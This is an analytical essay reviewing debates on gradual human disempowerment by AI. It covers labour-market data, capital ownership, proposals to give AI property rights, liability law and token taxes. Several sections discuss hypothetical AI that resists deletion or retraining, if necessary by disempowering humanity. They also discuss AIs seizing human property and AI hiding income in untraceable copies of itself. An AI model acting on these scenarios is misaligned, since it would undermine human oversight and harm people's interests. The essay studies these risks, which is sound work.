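Kulveit and colleagues describe two more pressures to use AI instead of people. An employer who hires a person has to deal with minimum wages, safety rules, social security contributions and income tax, and few equivalents apply to AI. People may also stop preparing for a job years before AI can do it. A student who expects AI to do tax returns by the time she qualifies will study something else, and a firm with the same expectation won't pay to train her. The resulting shortage of accountants gives firms another reason to use AI.

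Governments face competition too, since a country that insisted on human decisions in its army or ministries might fall behind one that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps unless many countries adopt them, because otherwise the countries that give up the most human involvement could end up with the most powerful economies.

Davidson thinks they overrate this pressure. Only dozens of people control the few countries and companies that lead in AI. Those people deal with one another repeatedly, so each can hold back, expecting the others to retaliate otherwise. The two petrol stations kept their prices high without an agreement for the same reason. Unlike the petrol stations, the leaders would also have AI advisers, which could truthfully warn everyone where the race was heading if developers had solved alignment.

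However, a petrol station can read its rival's prices from across the road, and Davidson himself says that two governments might find it much harder to check each other's AI. To confirm that a rival's AI will keep a promise, one country's AI might have to inspect all of its code and training data. The rival won't allow that, because it has the same difficulty confirming that the inspecting AI won't pass on what it learns.

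The paper's defenders have other reasons for doubt. Rivals who would all gain from a deal can still fail to agree on how to divide the gains. Leaders today often choose bad advisers when better ones are available. Even a leader who understands the situation perfectly might accept a bargain that keeps him rich and powerful for the next hundred years and then lets his AI do as it likes. As more people accept such bargains, others will find it harder to refuse and still keep up.

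Coordination seems most promising where one government can regulate all the competitors. If the law required every wholesaler to have a manager approve its orders, prices would rise to cover the $4 and no domestic firm would lose out to another, though importers could still undercut them all. The third premise is therefore weaker for competition within a country than for competition between countries, as long as the government wants to keep people involved.

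### How one loss could lead to another

The economy, culture and the state might correct each other. If people lose their wages to AI, for example, voters can demand that the state tax AI and pay those people an income.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that influence can flow through these links in any direction. Tobacco companies used their money for decades to shape public policy and public attitudes to smoking, and companies that profit from replacing people could do the same. A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. Suppose the state taxes AI and pays each of the town's 150 displaced accountants $60,000 a year. This restores their income, but they now depend on the state they used to help fund, and they would have no work to withhold if a later government threatened to cut the payments.

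In culture, harmful ideas have always needed people to spread them, and communities that adopted the most destructive ones tended to fail. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could keep an idea circulating no matter how badly it affected the people who believed it. They may most fear the idea that humanity should hand over as much power as possible to AI, because people who believed it would lose the will to resist in the other two domains.

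Davidson grants that this old limit on culture would disappear, and calls this one of the paper's best points. But he expects people with money to keep deciding which culture succeeds. People who let AI exploit them would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were thriving. A co-author of the paper, apparently Kulveit, replied that this treats tastes as fixed when culture largely creates them. His example was anonymous accounts, run from India and Pakistan by people with almost no economic power, that influence right-wing debate on American social media.

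Davidson also asks why the three systems wouldn't keep one another healthy, since they start out in fairly good condition. Nobody who replied to him fully answered this question.

The fourth premise explains how a loss of influence might grow once it had begun. But the links that spread the loss could also spread a recovery, as when voters force a government to regulate a company. Whether the losses would outpace the corrections depends on how strong the pressure to replace people with AI is.

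### Does the argument need disobedient AI?

Davidson mainly objects that the most convincing versions of the argument either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few people in power rather than none. If AI reliably obeys its owners, the people who command the most capable systems should keep their influence. He guesses that everybody losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

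Even if Davidson is right, nearly everyone could still lose their influence while a few executives kept theirs. He accepts this, and he also agrees that ordinary competition could concentrate power without anyone setting out to seize it. His objection therefore challenges the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but leaves much of the warning about institutions intact.

The two sides also mean different things by "aligned". One co-author, apparently Kulveit, calls an AI aligned if it does what its developer wants and approves, and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. By that standard, a tax ministry's AI could be perfectly aligned with the ministry yet serve neither the minister nor the public. He compares this to the British monarchy. Medieval kings had a large say over customs revenue and could spend it. Today's tax authority still collects money in the king's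 name, but the king has no real say in how the government uses it.

Another participant objects that kings didn't lose power quietly. Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament, and James II was deposed. Davidson asks why the people in charge of a ministry wouldn't notice that its AI was sidelining them and change its goals. The monarchy shows that a title can outlast its power, but it is poor evidence that people can lose power without noticing.

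In a middle case, AI doesn't seek power but serves people slightly badly. Davidson doubts this would last, because companies could set millions of AI researchers to work on the problem. A defender of the paper replies that a better-aligned AI might also be slower or more expensive, so competition could stop firms from using a solution they already had. That seems plausible, but then the AI in use would no longer be fully aligned.

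### Would people see it coming and resist?

A gradual process would leave time to respond, whereas a coup might not. Davidson expects people to understand the problem far better once it has started, and to have powerful AI to help them deal with it. He concludes that much of the work can wait.

Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios leave out how societies behave. The paper criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing feedback that makes the danger worse but hardly any that holds it back. In their account, people mostly watch as they lose their place, though in the past people have organised. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers recently went on strike for rules on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly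 skilled, which may make them better at organising than the textile workers were.

Jedlička also expects countries to follow many different paths rather than share one worldwide decline. He suggests that the European Union's protections for workers might soften the shock, and that China's government could control both the technology and the public's response more tightly. People might even react before the technology arrives. He calls this a "social singularity", a break in social life caused by people expecting a technological one. If enough people believed a forecast of disempowerment, their reaction could then keep it from coming true.

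This is a fair correction to predictions of a smooth decline, but resistance doesn't always work. Jedlička notes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. Kulveit and colleagues fear that a state with advanced AI could predict and suppress a revolt.

A strike also depends on the employer needing the workers, and AI would remove that need. Hollywood writers could put pressure on the studios because the studios needed scripts. If AI could write scripts that audiences liked just as much, the writers could still picket, but the studios could carry on without them. People's ability to resist may therefore be greatest before the harm is obvious, which is a problem for Davidson's suggestion that they can deal with it later.

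*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that governments that keep responding to the latest crisis let AI make more of their decisions and lose the experts who could have challenged those decisions. In Sahoo's simulations, people's capacity to govern falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years. Measures such as formal ways to contest AI decisions delay this to between 25 and 35 years. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts of actual dates. The mechanism is more believable than the timetable, since it resembles what happens when an accounting firm stops training juniors and later has nobody to review the AI's work.

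### What the labour data show so far

To respond in time, people would need to recognise the early signs. The job market is the most obvious place to look, but the US figures from late 2026 are hard to interpret.

Unemployment was 4 per cent in November, which is low by historical standards. But IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) reports that employers cut a net 6,000 jobs that month, and that officials revised the September and October figures down by a combined 78,000.

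Office workers have done worse than the overall rate suggests. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which estimates that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued, a shortfall of about 4.5 per cent. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers found that the shortfall came mostly from employers not hiring, rather than from layoffs. In industries that use a lot of AI, the share of job advertisements aimed at beginners was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

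The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The timing supports this explanation, since white-collar employment began to fall only a few months after ChatGPT's release, when AI could do far less office work than it can now.

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 job cuts between May 2023 and October 2026 that employers attributed to AI, or about 5,000 a month. It also estimates that building data centres has added 319,000 construction jobs since 2022, beyond the industry's normal trend. Subtracting one number from the other would not give AI's net effect on jobs, because they cover different periods. As IBTimes UK points out, the layoff count also includes announced cuts that may never have happened and leaves out jobs that firms stopped filling. The Burning Glass study suggests that those unfilled jobs make up most of the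 jobs lost to AI.

Employers' explanations aren't very reliable either. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas keeps a separate count, in which employers blamed AI for 38,579 cuts in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. These swings are too large to come from changes in what AI can do, so the count partly measures what companies choose to say about their layoffs.

Other estimates of AI's effect are modest. Earlier in 2026, Goldman estimated that AI was replacing about 25,000 jobs a month and creating about 9,000 by making workers more productive, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026). The net loss of about 16,000 a month is small for a country the size of the US, but some occupations have suffered much more. US call-centre employment is 39 per cent below its trend, according to Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000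 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026).

Infobae also reports on an OECD survey of more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries, including the United States. In the past year, 11 per cent of firms that use AI had cut staff, compared with 12 per cent of firms that don't. Of the firms that use AI, 39 per cent had added staff. The OECD concluded that AI has not been a major cause of job losses. That conclusion is reasonable for now, although growing firms may be more likely to adopt AI, which would hide some of AI's effect on jobs.

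None of this refutes Kulveit and colleagues, because their argument is about AI that can replace people in nearly every role, and today's AI can't. They include an illustration in which wages rise at first and then collapse shortly before full automation. Both they and people who think they are wrong would therefore expect good news about jobs at this stage. The missing white-collar jobs don't confirm the argument either, because a temporary slump in hiring would look much the same.

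The unemployment rate also misses losses of income and bargaining power. If 100 of the town's accountants took café jobs at half their old salary, they would lose much of both, but unemployment wouldn't rise. A fall in the labour share, or in the share of government revenue raised from wages, would be more informative. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking AI's own share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. A steady shift in several of these measures would be better evidence than a count of layoffs.

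Even a large wave of layoffs might be ambiguous. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports Goldman's finding that companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until downturns. If they do so again, the clearest sign that employers no longer need people would come during a recession, which would offer another explanation for the layoffs.

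## Would owning capital protect people's place in the economy?

Even if wages fell to nothing, people could still have an income from capital, such as factories, land, data centres and company shares. This is why Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, expects human owners to receive all the income if AI systems earn no wages. If AI systems do earn wages, he adds, those might fall to subsistence level, because companies can quickly build more computers to run more AI. If AI wages stayed high instead, governments could tax them at more than 50 per cent and give the money to people.

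This argument is about humanity as a whole. Davidson grants that only a small fraction of people would own enough capital to earn a significant income from it. In the United States, the poorer half of households owns 1.1 per cent of shares and mutual funds, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). If income from shares replaced wages and nobody's holdings changed, the average household in that half would get about 2 per cent of the national average. It would receive $60,000 a year only if the national average were about $2.7 million. The 1.1 per cent leaves out homes and pension rights, but a home only saves its owner rent and doesn't entitle her to any of an AI company's profits.

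The richest 1 per cent of US households held 31.7 per cent of the country's wealth in the third quarter of 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) puts their wealth at $55 trillion, nearly as much as that of the bottom 90 per cent. Their share was the highest since the Federal Reserve began tracking it in 1989, according to CBS News.

Saving more to buy shares is also risky. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) reports that American households had a record 33 per cent of their wealth in shares at the end of 2025, compared with about 27 per cent at the peak of the internet boom in 2000. Someone who bought shares as insurance against AI could lose much of her money if the AI boom ended in a recession, and she might lose her job too.

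### How old wealth falls behind

Even people who own a lot today might not keep their place. Before the Industrial Revolution, a small class of landowners held most of Europe's capital and ran most of its governments. Within 100 to 200 years, industrialists had overtaken them, in many countries without violence. This happened even though industry needed enormous investments in canals, railways and mills, which the landowners seemed well placed to own.

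This was partly because the new kinds of capital grew much faster than farmland. Landowners also knew what a field was worth to a farmer but not to a mill owner, so they couldn't charge the mill owner as much as he would have paid. And the owner of a successful mill could use its profits to build the next one, which gave outsiders little chance to buy in.

A modern saver who tries to avoid the landowners' mistake by putting her money in an index fund, which buys a little of every large company on the stock market, could still miss much of the growth. In a period of rapid change, much of it happens in companies that are too new to be on the stock market or whose founders keep most of the shares.

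Suppose people own $90 of every $100 of capital and AI systems own the other $10. If people's capital grew by 5 per cent a year and AI's by 15 per cent, AI systems would own more than half of all capital after 25 years.

| Years from now | People's capital | AI's capital | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $90 | $10 | 90% |
| 20 | $239 | $164 | 59% |
| 40 | $634 | $2,679 | 19% |

This would be relative disempowerment, since people are seven times as rich after 40 years.

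People's share of capital depends on how much faster AI's capital grows than theirs. If AI's capital grew by 6 per cent a year, people would still own 86 per cent after 40 years. Davidson expects people to have very capable AI investing for them, so their returns might match AI's. Their capital could still grow more slowly, because people have to live on it. If both earned 15 per cent a year but people spent two-thirds of their earnings, people's capital would grow by only 5 per cent. An AI that had to cover only its running costs could reinvest the rest.

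The comparison with landowners is imperfect because they fell behind other people, while humans as a whole still owned all capital. Humanity's share could fall only if AI systems kept what they earned.

### Who keeps the money?

AI systems can't own anything under current law because they lack legal personhood. Davidson doesn't see why competition would change this. An investor who lets an AI manage her money without supervision can move as fast as an AI that manages its own money, and she still owns the proceeds.

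He does see two ways for AI to end up with the money. Governments could give AI systems the right to own property, or AI systems could make more and more decisions in people's name without representing them properly. In the second case, people would still legally own their capital but lose the use of it. Somebody who owns a small share of each of 500 companies has little reason to study any of them. Suppose a company's AI managers advise buying more computers every year instead of paying a dividend. They might be right every time, but the shareholders couldn't tell, and they would never receive any income unless they sold their shares.

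Davidson also describes a cultural route, which he found more convincing than he had expected. People might gradually come to accept AI systems spending resources on their own projects. Those who objected would start fewer AI companies and so own a shrinking share of the economy.

Kulveit points out that ownership also depends on a state willing to enforce it. A retired accountant with $500,000 in shares might get $20,000 a year from them, but she can't collect that money herself if the company withholds it. An employer who stops paying workers soon loses them, whereas a data centre keeps running even if its owners get no dividends. If a government no longer needed people's work or taxes, their shares would be safe only as long as it was willing to defend them.

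### Spreading the ownership

Governments could try to spread ownership of capital more widely while voters can still make them do it. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026), of the research organisation Epoch AI, rank the main proposals by how much control each gives citizens over the capital itself. They do not consider how a government would raise the money.

| Scheme | What citizens receive | Their say over the capital |
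|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners | None |
| Universal basic income | Regular cash from the government | They elect the politicians who tax and regulate companies |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from shares the government owns | The government also votes as a shareholder on their behalf |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | They vote as shareholders themselves |
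| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Equipment or buildings of their own, with a device to shut them down | They can stop production |

A basic income lasts only as long as governments keep paying it and can tax the companies that earn the money. Shares still pay dividends if a company moves abroad. The town that lost its accountants couldn't tax the distant company that sold the bookkeeping agent, but it would have got some of the money back if it had owned shares in that company.

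Trammell and Ho point out that a democratic government's fund might give citizens more influence than millions of separate shareholdings would. If citizens individually own 60 per cent of a company but only one in 20 of them votes, they vote just 3 per cent of the shares, and a founder with 10 per cent can outvote them. A fund could vote the full 60 per cent as a block, though it could also ignore what the citizens want.

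Trammell and Ho concede that kill switches might sound cartoonish and would be immensely risky if governments introduced them badly. The switches are meant to replace the strike by letting people whose labour nobody needs turn off machines instead of stopping work. But if the machines also grew their food, people would depend on them too much to turn them off, like the clients who couldn't do without a faulty bookkeeping agent just before the tax deadline.

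Whether citizens need this much control depends on how long governments would keep supporting people whose work had no value. Kulveit and colleagues would expect that support to fade. But rich countries already spend heavily on people who don't work, especially the elderly. Trammell and Ho think such support could continue indefinitely, because taxpayers fund a legal system that punishes any of them who stop paying.

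The elderly are weaker evidence than they seem, however. Most of them worked for decades, and nearly all younger taxpayers expect to be old one day, so they have a personal reason to support the elderly. Owners of AI companies don't expect to become unemployed, so they don't have the same reason to support people who are.

Another argument for giving people cash is that they could buy shares with it if they wanted the security. Trammell and Ho give several reasons a government might still insist on shares. People who are used to earning wages may save too little. If a few owners control most of the capital, they could gain undue political influence, which would harm even people who had invested sensibly. And some private companies may accept only large investors, so a national fund could buy shares that households can't, which would partly solve the problem with index funds.

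If people can sell their shares, ownership may soon become concentrated again. In the early 1990s, many Russians sold the vouchers they could exchange for shares in state companies, often for very little. A government could ban people from selling their shares, but they then couldn't sell them to raise cash in an emergency.

### Property rights for AI as a peace offering

These schemes are meant to keep capital under human ownership. Some writers propose letting AI systems own part of it, so that the AIs would have something to lose if the property system collapsed.

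Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider AI systems that are capable enough to threaten people and have goals their owners don't share. Salib is a law professor and Goldstein a philosopher. Under present law, such a system is its developer's property. The developer has good reason to delete or retrain it, and the system has good reason to prevent that, if necessary by permanently disempowering humanity. They model this as a game in which each side either attacks the other or leaves it alone:

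| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each ends up with 1,000 instead of 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't deter it, because it already expects to be deleted. An agreement not to attack wouldn't help either, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

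A court can enforce small contracts, though. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to spend on its own goals. In the model, each such trade is worth 3 to each side, while a successful attack is worth 5,000. But an attack would end trading, and 1,667 trades are worth 5,001. Salib and Goldstein would therefore give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, all of which corporations already have. They would not let AI systems copy or improve themselves freely, or keep their workings private.

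In this game, the value of peace depends on future trade, because each side keeps its past profits if it attacks. An AI that expects only 500 more useful trades with people would gain 1,500 from peace and 5,000 from a successful attack.

Salib and Goldstein also leave out discounting, the practice of giving later gains less weight. They write that including it would generally just mean that peace takes more trades to pay off, but sometimes no number of trades would be enough. If each trade counts for 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000. For peace to pay off, trades would have to follow one another quickly enough that the discount between them is tiny, which seems plausible if people and AI make billions of contracts.

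Even with enough trade, peace isn't guaranteed, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking too. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting the rights would signal that people intend to cooperate.

Their argument depends on human work remaining valuable to AI, which they say is possible but not certain. They appeal to comparative advantage, but Restrepo's wage ceiling shows that this doesn't guarantee decent pay. They add that the value of human work depends largely on what AI is short of. If it is short of computer chips, it gains by hiring people to maintain its servers, because people don't run on chips. If it is short of energy, people compete with it for the energy they need to live, and the AI would do better to take that energy and do the maintenance itself.

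Peace could also leave people with very little. Salib and Goldstein describe a war that would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than that. If AI instead had a 95 per cent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1 per cent of resources, AI could expect about 94 per cent from fighting. It would then have no reason to accept a peace deal that left people with more than about 6 per cent.

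To stop AI from becoming that strong, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to AI's rights. For example, the law could forbid AI systems to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight. Fines would deter violations because the AI would have money to lose. But regulators would still have to notice violations by systems that may be much faster than they are.

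Salib and Goldstein think the rights would make a difference only to AI of middling power, because people can control weaker systems without them and much stronger ones would have no reason to cooperate. In the middle range, they argue, rights can't make war more likely, because in their model war is almost certain without rights. That conclusion depends on the numbers in the first table. If overseers could contain such a system, giving it these rights would create a new danger.

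### The fear of being next

Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that AI has any use for people. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells AI training environments. In his version, people could live entirely on rents and dividends. AI systems would leave people's property alone because each system would worry that its own might be taken next.

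Assadi's example is Alaska, whose property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states have enough votes to amend the US constitution and take it all, and they would easily win a war. He thinks the main reason they don't is that nobody would feel their property was safe afterwards, so people would stop working and investing. He points to Soviet Russia, which seized industry and banned private trade between 1918 and 1921. Industrial output fell by about 80 per cent, though there was also a civil war.

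One of Salib and Goldstein's examples, the Portuguese Inquisition, both supports and undermines this argument. The Inquisition took everything its victims owned, and it often targeted wealthy merchants of Jewish descent. As Assadi would predict, foreigners grew reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchant, because they couldn't recover a loan once the borrower was in prison. But the Inquisition didn't stop, because it kept the money while other people bore most of the cost.

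Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, questioned Assadi in the episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. His main objection was that AI systems could draw the line between those who do useful work and those who don't. People would fall in the second group, and a working AI would have no reason to feel threatened. The objection is even more damaging to Salib and Goldstein's version of the argument, which they agree would fail if people had nothing left to trade.

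Assadi replied that AIs that are useful today will later become obsolete. An AI that expects better models to replace it, and hopes to keep its savings, would not want a rule that lets others take property from those who are no longer useful. Young taxpayers support pensions for the same reason. The argument holds only if AI keeps improving and older systems can't be upgraded to keep up. Filan thought upgrades might well be easier for AI than for people.

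Assadi thinks that even if the strongest AI systems knew they would never become obsolete, they would hesitate to rob people, because weaker systems might refuse to work if they saw it happen. Filan answered that the strongest systems could destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the same computers. Assadi replied that the weaker ones could wreck the computers first. Neither claimed to know how easy that would be.

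Filan also pointed out that people kill pigs without worrying that something more powerful might one day treat people the same way. Assadi replied that pigs can't understand or keep a bargain, and that most people have never considered the possibility of stronger beings, whereas every AI will know that better ones are coming. Filan answered that people who work on AI risk have certainly considered it, and most of them still aren't vegetarian.

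People can at least understand a bargain. Assadi compared people to a man selling ice cream on a beach, who couldn't follow Amazon's internal systems but doesn't lose his property to Amazon. The comparison leaves out the government, which is stronger than Amazon and protects both Amazon and the seller. If AI systems were stronger than any government, the seller would have to rely on the AI systems' good sense.

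One AI's decision to seize property might also be enough to bring down the system of property rights. Filan imagined that each AI had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing somebody's property, and that others would have less reason to hold back once one had done it. With 20 independent AIs, the chance that at least one seizes property is about 10 per cent, and with 200 it is 63 per cent. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but thought AIs might police one another to protect the system they all relied on.

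The fear of being next also does little to prevent partial seizures. In the early 1800s, Thomas Jefferson wanted Native American tribes to take up modern farming, which needs less land than hunting, and then give up most of their territory in semi-forced sales. Assadi accepts that this made economic sense, whether or not it was just. By the same reasoning, AI systems could take much of what people own but leave them enough to keep everybody else calm.

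A more practical difficulty is that companies may not want to build AI that keeps its own wages. Filan had raised this with Salib as well, suggesting that the proposal might really be a way to pause AI development. Assadi answered that companies could train AI systems to hand over their wages voluntarily, which would give them a commercial reason to work on alignment. But as Filan said, a company able to do that could probably make its AI do whatever the company wanted, and wouldn't need property rights for safety. Assadi replied that the first systems may be easy to align but the values of later ones may drift, and that property rights would then protect people.

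Assadi puts the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction at 5 to 10 per cent if governments follow his advice, and perhaps twice that if they don't. These are guesses. Most of the remaining risk comes from a case his argument can't cover, in which one AI or a tightly coordinated group rapidly outgrows the rest of the economy and no longer depends on it.

Neither proposal guarantees that people would keep their share of the economy. In an online discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a reader asked whether AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. The authors replied that it depends partly on whether people can still produce some things better or more cheaply than AI. Assadi expects AI to own most property in the end, because it will earn more than people and invest the money.

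If AI systems had property rights, the premise Davidson disputes would be true by law, and the 90 and 10 per cent in the earlier example could start to diverge. Assadi suggests a compromise in which whoever creates an AI keeps part of its earnings. If the public received half of AI's gains every year and invested them at its usual 5 per cent return, people would own 84 per cent of all capital after 40 years, compared with 19 per cent without the payments. But this assumes that AI systems would keep earning as much and would pay what they owed even once they were rich enough to resist.

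## Which laws and taxes could limit AI's effects?

A government can tax an AI system's earnings or punish its mistakes only if it can identify a person or company that is liable. At present that is usually easy. *Operational Agency* (2026) explains that current law treats AI as property, with no rights or duties, so courts look for the person or company behind it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed a customer. The airline argued that the chatbot was in effect a separate entity, responsible for its own statements. The tribunal called this argument "remarkable" and held the airline responsible.

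### Whose act was it?

Fagan (2026) imagines a harder case in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*. Parent, Inc. builds an AI agent, Orphan AI, to search patent databases for missing inventions that would link existing ones. Parent also gives it a general instruction to make a profit. Without Parent's knowledge, Orphan AI finds several such inventions, sets up Orphan, Inc., sells medical software based on them and keeps the money.

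Fagan, a law professor, thinks existing law can handle most of this. An American corporation must have human directors, so Orphan AI couldn't lawfully set one up alone. A limited liability company might survive without human members, but perhaps for no longer than about 90 days. Even if legislators allowed companies with nobody in them, courts could hold Parent strictly liable for the harm, however careful it had been. Parent would also own Orphan, Inc. under the doctrine of accession, the rule that gives a calf to the owner of the cow. Fagan also supports this on economic grounds, since Parent would invest less in its AI if it couldn't keep what the AI discovered.

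These measures don't help if nobody can trace an orphan AI to its owner. An owner might lose the records, or deliberately build an untraceable AI to escape tax and liability. Fagan's example is software that prepares tax returns. If two such services each charge $100 per customer and cost $80 to run, and tax takes a quarter of the profit, the traceable service keeps $15 per customer and the untraceable one, which pays no tax, keeps $20. The untraceable service can therefore cut its price to $95 and still make as much as its rival, so the market would gradually favour untraceable AI.

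Fagan proposes a version of finders keepers for untraceable AIs. One on a firm's private servers would belong to that firm, while one on a public cloud would belong to whoever first gained control of it. The new owner would pay the taxes and be liable for any harm. Nobody would want to own an AI that did mostly harm, so governments or charities could offer bounties for capturing it. Finders would also need a way to prove that an AI had no owner, or the rule would reward theft.

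Courts could also act against the AI itself. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, point out that when a ship's owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay for the damage it caused. A court could similarly seize an agent's funds or software. To allow this, legislators could give agents a small part of legal personhood, the status that lets an entity own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. They could let people sue an agent without letting the agent vote or sue anyone. This proposal is much narrower than giving AI systems property so that they have a stake in peace.

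Unlike a ship, however, an AI could copy itself. Fagan objects that an AI with legal personality could create untraceable AIs of its own and hide its income in them, just as a human owner might.

Blycha and colleagues would rather establish responsibility before an agent acts. In their example, an agent called Alice makes payments for a bank, and another called Bob manages cash for Globex, one of the bank's corporate customers. At present, the agents' digital keys show only that each may connect to the other's systems. The credit agreement between the companies and the limits on each agent's authority are recorded in documents and separate systems that neither agent can read while it works.

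The proposed system would put those terms into a form that software can check. Suppose Globex lets Bob order payments of up to $50,000, and Bob tries to order one of $80,000:

1. Both companies have already registered their agents, so the record ties Bob to Globex and Alice to the bank.
2. Before Bob's order goes out, separate software called a legal interlock compares it with the limit Globex set.
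3. The interlock can allow the order, refuse it or pass it to somebody else to decide. Here it refuses, and no money moves.
4. If Bob then orders $40,000, the order goes to the bank with a signed credential showing Bob's authority, and Alice's own interlock checks it against the credit agreement.
5. Each side records which version of the rules it applied and what it decided. Other software compares the two records afterwards.

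Any agent that Bob created would have to be registered before it acted, and could never have more authority than Bob. Rules like these could have stopped Orphan AI when it tried to create its successor.

Nobody has yet tested the design at scale, which Blycha and colleagues list among their open questions. They also have a commercial interest in it, since they invite governments and companies to approach them about building it. A spending limit is easy to code, but a duty such as good faith needs an algorithm that interprets what the agent is doing, and that algorithm can be wrong. An agent running on unsupervised hardware would never appear in the register. Registered businesses could refuse to deal with it, but the penalty would be severe only if every bank did so.

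The records might also help regulators watch whole markets. Blycha and colleagues suggest that records from many agents could reveal a pattern that no single agent shows. But their central record leaves out the business content of each exchange, so it might not contain the prices a regulator would need to spot collusion. And the bookkeeping agent would pass every check while putting the town's accountants out of work, because it had full authority to do what it did.

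### Making firms pay for harm

Once the law ties an AI agent to a firm, courts can make the firm pay for the agent's mistakes. Firms tend to neglect checking work whose failures mostly hurt other people, and this liability gives them a reason to check it. How much they check depends on the kind of liability.

Under a negligence rule, a firm pays damages only if it took too little care. A firm that knows how much checking courts expect will do that much, but courts have had few chances to decide how much checking an AI agent needs. A lawsuit in California may soon give them another. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company had endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

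Strict liability avoids the question of how much care is enough, because the firm pays however careful it was. But it can discourage firms from checking for violations. Suppose a firm's agents break the law ten times a year, and regulators find out about one of those violations, for which the firm pays $1 million. By keeping and reviewing detailed logs, the firm could prevent five of the ten violations. But the logs would also help regulators prove four of the other five, so the firm would pay $4 million even though its agents did half as much harm.

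*Operational Agency* cites an economic argument for one remedy, making a company's liability depend on how much it invests in monitoring and policing itself. With a 90 per cent discount for firms that monitor their agents and report what they find, this firm's bill would be $400,000, and it would gain from keeping the logs as long as they cost less than $600,000 a year. The discount has to depend on real monitoring, because otherwise a firm could claim it just for buying the cheapest AI checker on the market.

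A firm also can't pay more than it owns. If a start-up with $100,000 runs an agent that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 million of damage, the expected damage is $100,000, but the start-up expects to lose only $1,000. Legislators could require it to buy insurance, and full cover would have to cost at least $100,000 unless the start-up could show that its checks had reduced the risk. Blycha and colleagues worry that strict liability would deter firms from using agents if they had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. Deterring this start-up would be the right result unless the agent was worth more than $100,000 to its users.

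Liability can reduce fraud, accidents and careless errors. It doesn't help the accountants, because taking customers from a rival by charging less isn't a legal wrong. If courts made firms compensate everyone who lost business to them, they would penalise competition in general, including the competition that makes bookkeeping cheaper.

### Taxing tokens

Taxes can reach lawful uses of AI. They may also become necessary if wages shrink and taxes on work bring in less. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, quote a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most a government can raise from labour:

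maximum labour tax revenue ÷ GDP = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of national income that goes to capital, and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when taxes on it rise. If ε is 0.5 and capital takes 40 per cent of income, the maximum is 46 per cent of GDP. If capital takes 90 per cent, the maximum is less than 10 per cent of GDP, which wouldn't pay for a modern state.

Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax to fill part of the gap. AI companies commonly charge for each token that a model reads or writes. The tax would add a percentage to that charge, so a 10 per cent tax on $1 worth of tokens would raise 10 cents. The revenue would go to the customer's country, so countries without AI companies or data centres would also receive some.

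The proposal exempts businesses that buy AI to make something else, and taxes only final consumption. Economists often recommend this for consumption taxes, because a tax on what businesses buy can distort how they produce things. But the exemption leaves a large gap. If a furniture maker replaces its designers with AI, it pays no tax on the tokens it uses, and neither do the customers who buy its chairs. An ordinary value-added tax on the chairs would raise money from the sale without requiring a count of tokens. Irwin and colleagues also want to remove the tax advantage that firms get from choosing machines over people, but a tax that exempts firms would do little to remove it.

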